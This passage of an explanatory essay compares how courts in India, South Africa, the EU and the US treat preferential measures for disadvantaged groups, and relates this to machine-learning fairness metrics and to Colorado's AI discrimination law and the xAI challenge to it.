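India's Supreme Court took this view in *State of Kerala v. N. M. Thomas* (1976). Kerala required clerks to pass tests for promotion, but gave clerks from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with a long history of exclusion, extra time to pass after being promoted. In 1972, 34 of 51 promotions went to clerks from these groups who had not yet passed. Thomas, who had passed but was not promoted, sued. The extra time was close to a lower cut-off, because it let clerks be promoted before they met a standard that Thomas had already met.

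A majority upheld the exemption. India's constitution guarantees equal opportunity in public employment, and a separate clause provides that nothing in the guarantee prevents the state from reserving posts for backward classes. Lawyers had often read that clause as an exception to the guarantee, but the majority read it as a statement of what equal opportunity already involves when people start from very unequal positions. The state could therefore help these clerks in ways other than reserving posts, as long as the help was reasonable and preserved basic efficiency.

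In *Minister of Finance v. Van Heerden* (2004), South Africa's Constitutional Court rejected a claim of unfair discrimination in parliamentary pensions. Between 1994 and 1999, the state paid larger contributions for most members of parliament who had first taken their seats in 1994 than for members who had served under apartheid and had earlier pensions. Van Heerden, one of the longer-serving members, brought the claim. Justice Dikgang Moseneke wrote that measures to repair past disadvantage are an integral part of equality rather than a deviation from it.

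Under the court's test, a measure must target people whom unfair discrimination has disadvantaged, be designed to protect or advance them, and promote equality. A measure can meet the first requirement even if a few members of the favoured group were not disadvantaged, as long as the overwhelming majority were. The court thus tolerates the imprecision that Roberts held against Harvard. But the measure must not be an abuse of power or do such undue harm to the people left out that it threatens the constitution's long-term aims.

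Despite that limit, the Constitutional Court in 2014 upheld a decision not to promote Renate Barnard, a white police officer who had scored highest for a post. The national commissioner had left the post vacant because appointing her would have worsened the racial balance at that rank. Barnard lost a promotion and no Black officer gained one at that point, so the case comes close to levelling down.

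### Rulings that permit and provisions that oblige

None of these rulings establishes that a state must adopt a preference. The South African constitution provides that measures to advance disadvantaged people "may be taken". India's Supreme Court held in *Mukesh Kumar v. State of Uttarakhand* (2020) that a state government has no duty to reserve posts in promotions and that no individual can demand it. A preference can therefore be part of equality without anyone having a right to it.

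Other provisions impose a duty to favour disadvantaged groups. South Africa's Employment Equity Act of 1998 requires larger employers (since 2025, those with at least 50 employees) to take affirmative action for Black people, women and people with disabilities. The measures include preferential treatment and numerical goals but exclude quotas, and appointees must be suitably qualified. The Act thus gives employers the task that someone must have for premise 4 to hold. India's constitution likewise requires that seats in parliament be reserved for the Scheduled Castes and Tribes.

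The broadest duty is in the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, which the UN adopted in 1965. Article 1(4) excludes certain temporary measures to advance disadvantaged racial groups from the definition of racial discrimination. Under Article 2(2), states "shall, when the circumstances so warrant", take special and concrete measures to ensure the adequate development and protection of such groups. The measures must not lead to separate rights for different races or continue after they have achieved their aims. In 2009 the committee that monitors the convention said that "shall" creates an obligation and that "special measures" can include preferential schemes.

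But Article 2(2) does not mention university cut-offs. A state could try to comply through schools, housing or health care, and anyone who wanted a lower cut-off would have to show that these measures were not enough. The United States has been a party since 1994, but declared on ratifying that the treaty would not be enforceable in its courts without further legislation, so Carmen could not use Article 2(2) to demand a place.

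### Fairness measures that keep or change existing bias

Legal ideas of equality also affect which fairness measures a company should use. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, divides these measures by how they treat inequality that already exists in the data. A bias-preserving measure uses the recorded decisions or results as the standard and tests whether the algorithm's errors fall equally on each group. A bias-transforming measure does not treat those records as a neutral starting point. The paper classes thirteen of twenty common measures as bias-preserving.

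Their test classes a measure as bias-preserving if an algorithm that reproduced the data perfectly would automatically satisfy it, and as bias-transforming if not. Suppose the firm with 80 applicants had 44 posts instead of 30. Of the applicants, 24 of the 40 advantaged and 20 of the 40 disadvantaged were capable, so with perfect prediction the firm would hire exactly those 44 people. Error rates would be zero in both groups, and therefore equal. But the firm would hire 60% of the advantaged applicants and 50% of the disadvantaged ones, which violates demographic parity. Equal error rates are therefore bias-preserving, while demographic parity is bias-transforming. The reasoning is close to that of Kasy and Abebe's Observation 1.

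Wachter and her co-authors argue that EU law aims at both equal treatment and substantive equality, which includes removing the effects of past disadvantage. A company that relies on a bias-preserving measure may therefore have to justify the resulting disparity under the EU's rules on indirect discrimination, which resemble American disparate impact. They recommend conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted among people who are alike in some chosen respect. In the example, disadvantaged applicants make up 56% of those rejected and 45% of those hired.

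Whether an auditor finds a disparity in this example can depend on which applicants the auditor compares. There is no disparity among equally capable applicants, because the firm hires every capable person and nobody else, but one may remain among applicants from similar neighbourhoods. Choosing between these comparisons requires a judgement about which differences are unjust, as premise 2 does, and people can overlook that choice when they use the word "bias".

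An employer that finds a disparity could advertise more widely, train applicants or drop a doubtful criterion. Adding points for every woman instead would conflict with the rulings in *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson*. EU law may require an employer to justify an unequal result while forbidding the most direct way to equalise it.

### Colorado's exclusion for diversity

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex or other protected characteristics, but excluded using a system for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

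Opponents described the exclusion more broadly. Elon Musk's company xAI argued in its complaint of 9 April 2026 that the act outlawed discrimination while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department (2026) called it a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms designed to advance diversity. Both descriptions omit the reference to expanding a pool. A university that used AI to find promising minority students and invite them to apply would clearly have fitted the exclusion. Admitting Carmen below John's cut-off probably would not have qualified, because choosing from a pool of applicants does not expand it. The wording was less clear for a bank, which could argue that lending to more minority borrowers expands its pool of customers.

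Even on the broad reading, the exclusion only limited the meaning of a term in this act. Federal law still applied, so a university that relied on the exclusion to adopt a racial cut-off would have lost under the Harvard ruling.

The Justice Department joined xAI's case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It attacked both the exclusion and the duty to prevent unintended disparate impact. It argued that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until racial disparities disappeared, so the state was in effect coercing them to consider race. This argument goes well beyond the Harvard ruling, which concerned universities that treated applicants differently by race. If courts accepted it, even searching for a neutral test with less unequal results might become suspect.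 The act gave companies some protection against such pressure, since it covered only "unlawful" impacts and required reasonable care, not equal results.

No court has decided the question. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that suspends enforcement of the act and of any replacement passed in the same session. The suspension lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The Clearinghouse's docket, last updated in mid-November, lists no request or ruling.

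Meanwhile the Colorado General Assembly replaced the act before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, no definition of the term and no exclusion for diversity. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. On request, it must also let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. The state's rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

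Colorado has therefore neither endorsed preferential algorithms nor newly banned them. The replacement leaves the state's existing anti-discrimination law in force and provides that using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim. Carmen and John would both have to rely on that state law or on federal law. xAI's objection to the exclusion no longer clearly applies to any provision, although the company may amend its complaint. The repealed act remains a political symbol. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned it in July 2026.

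### What law can show about justice

The comparison shows that preferential treatment can coexist with equality before the law, contrary to one simple objection. Courts in India and South Africa have upheld preferences for decades in legal systems that also forbid discrimination. Experience there and in Europe also suggests that a defensible rule might need safeguards such as an end date, attention to individuals and a limit on the harm to those left out.

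The disagreement between courts is weaker evidence about justice than it looks, because judges interpret different texts. South Africa's constitution expressly allows measures for disadvantaged groups, while the American Equal Protection Clause guarantees equal protection in general terms. A South African judge and an American judge could agree on what justice requires and still decide John's case differently.

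Law can change what an institution ought to do. A South African employer has a duty to favour disadvantaged groups partly because the legislature gave it one. But the existence of a legal duty does not show that the law is just. Apartheid statutes also legally required employers to favour a group, by reserving skilled jobs for white workers.
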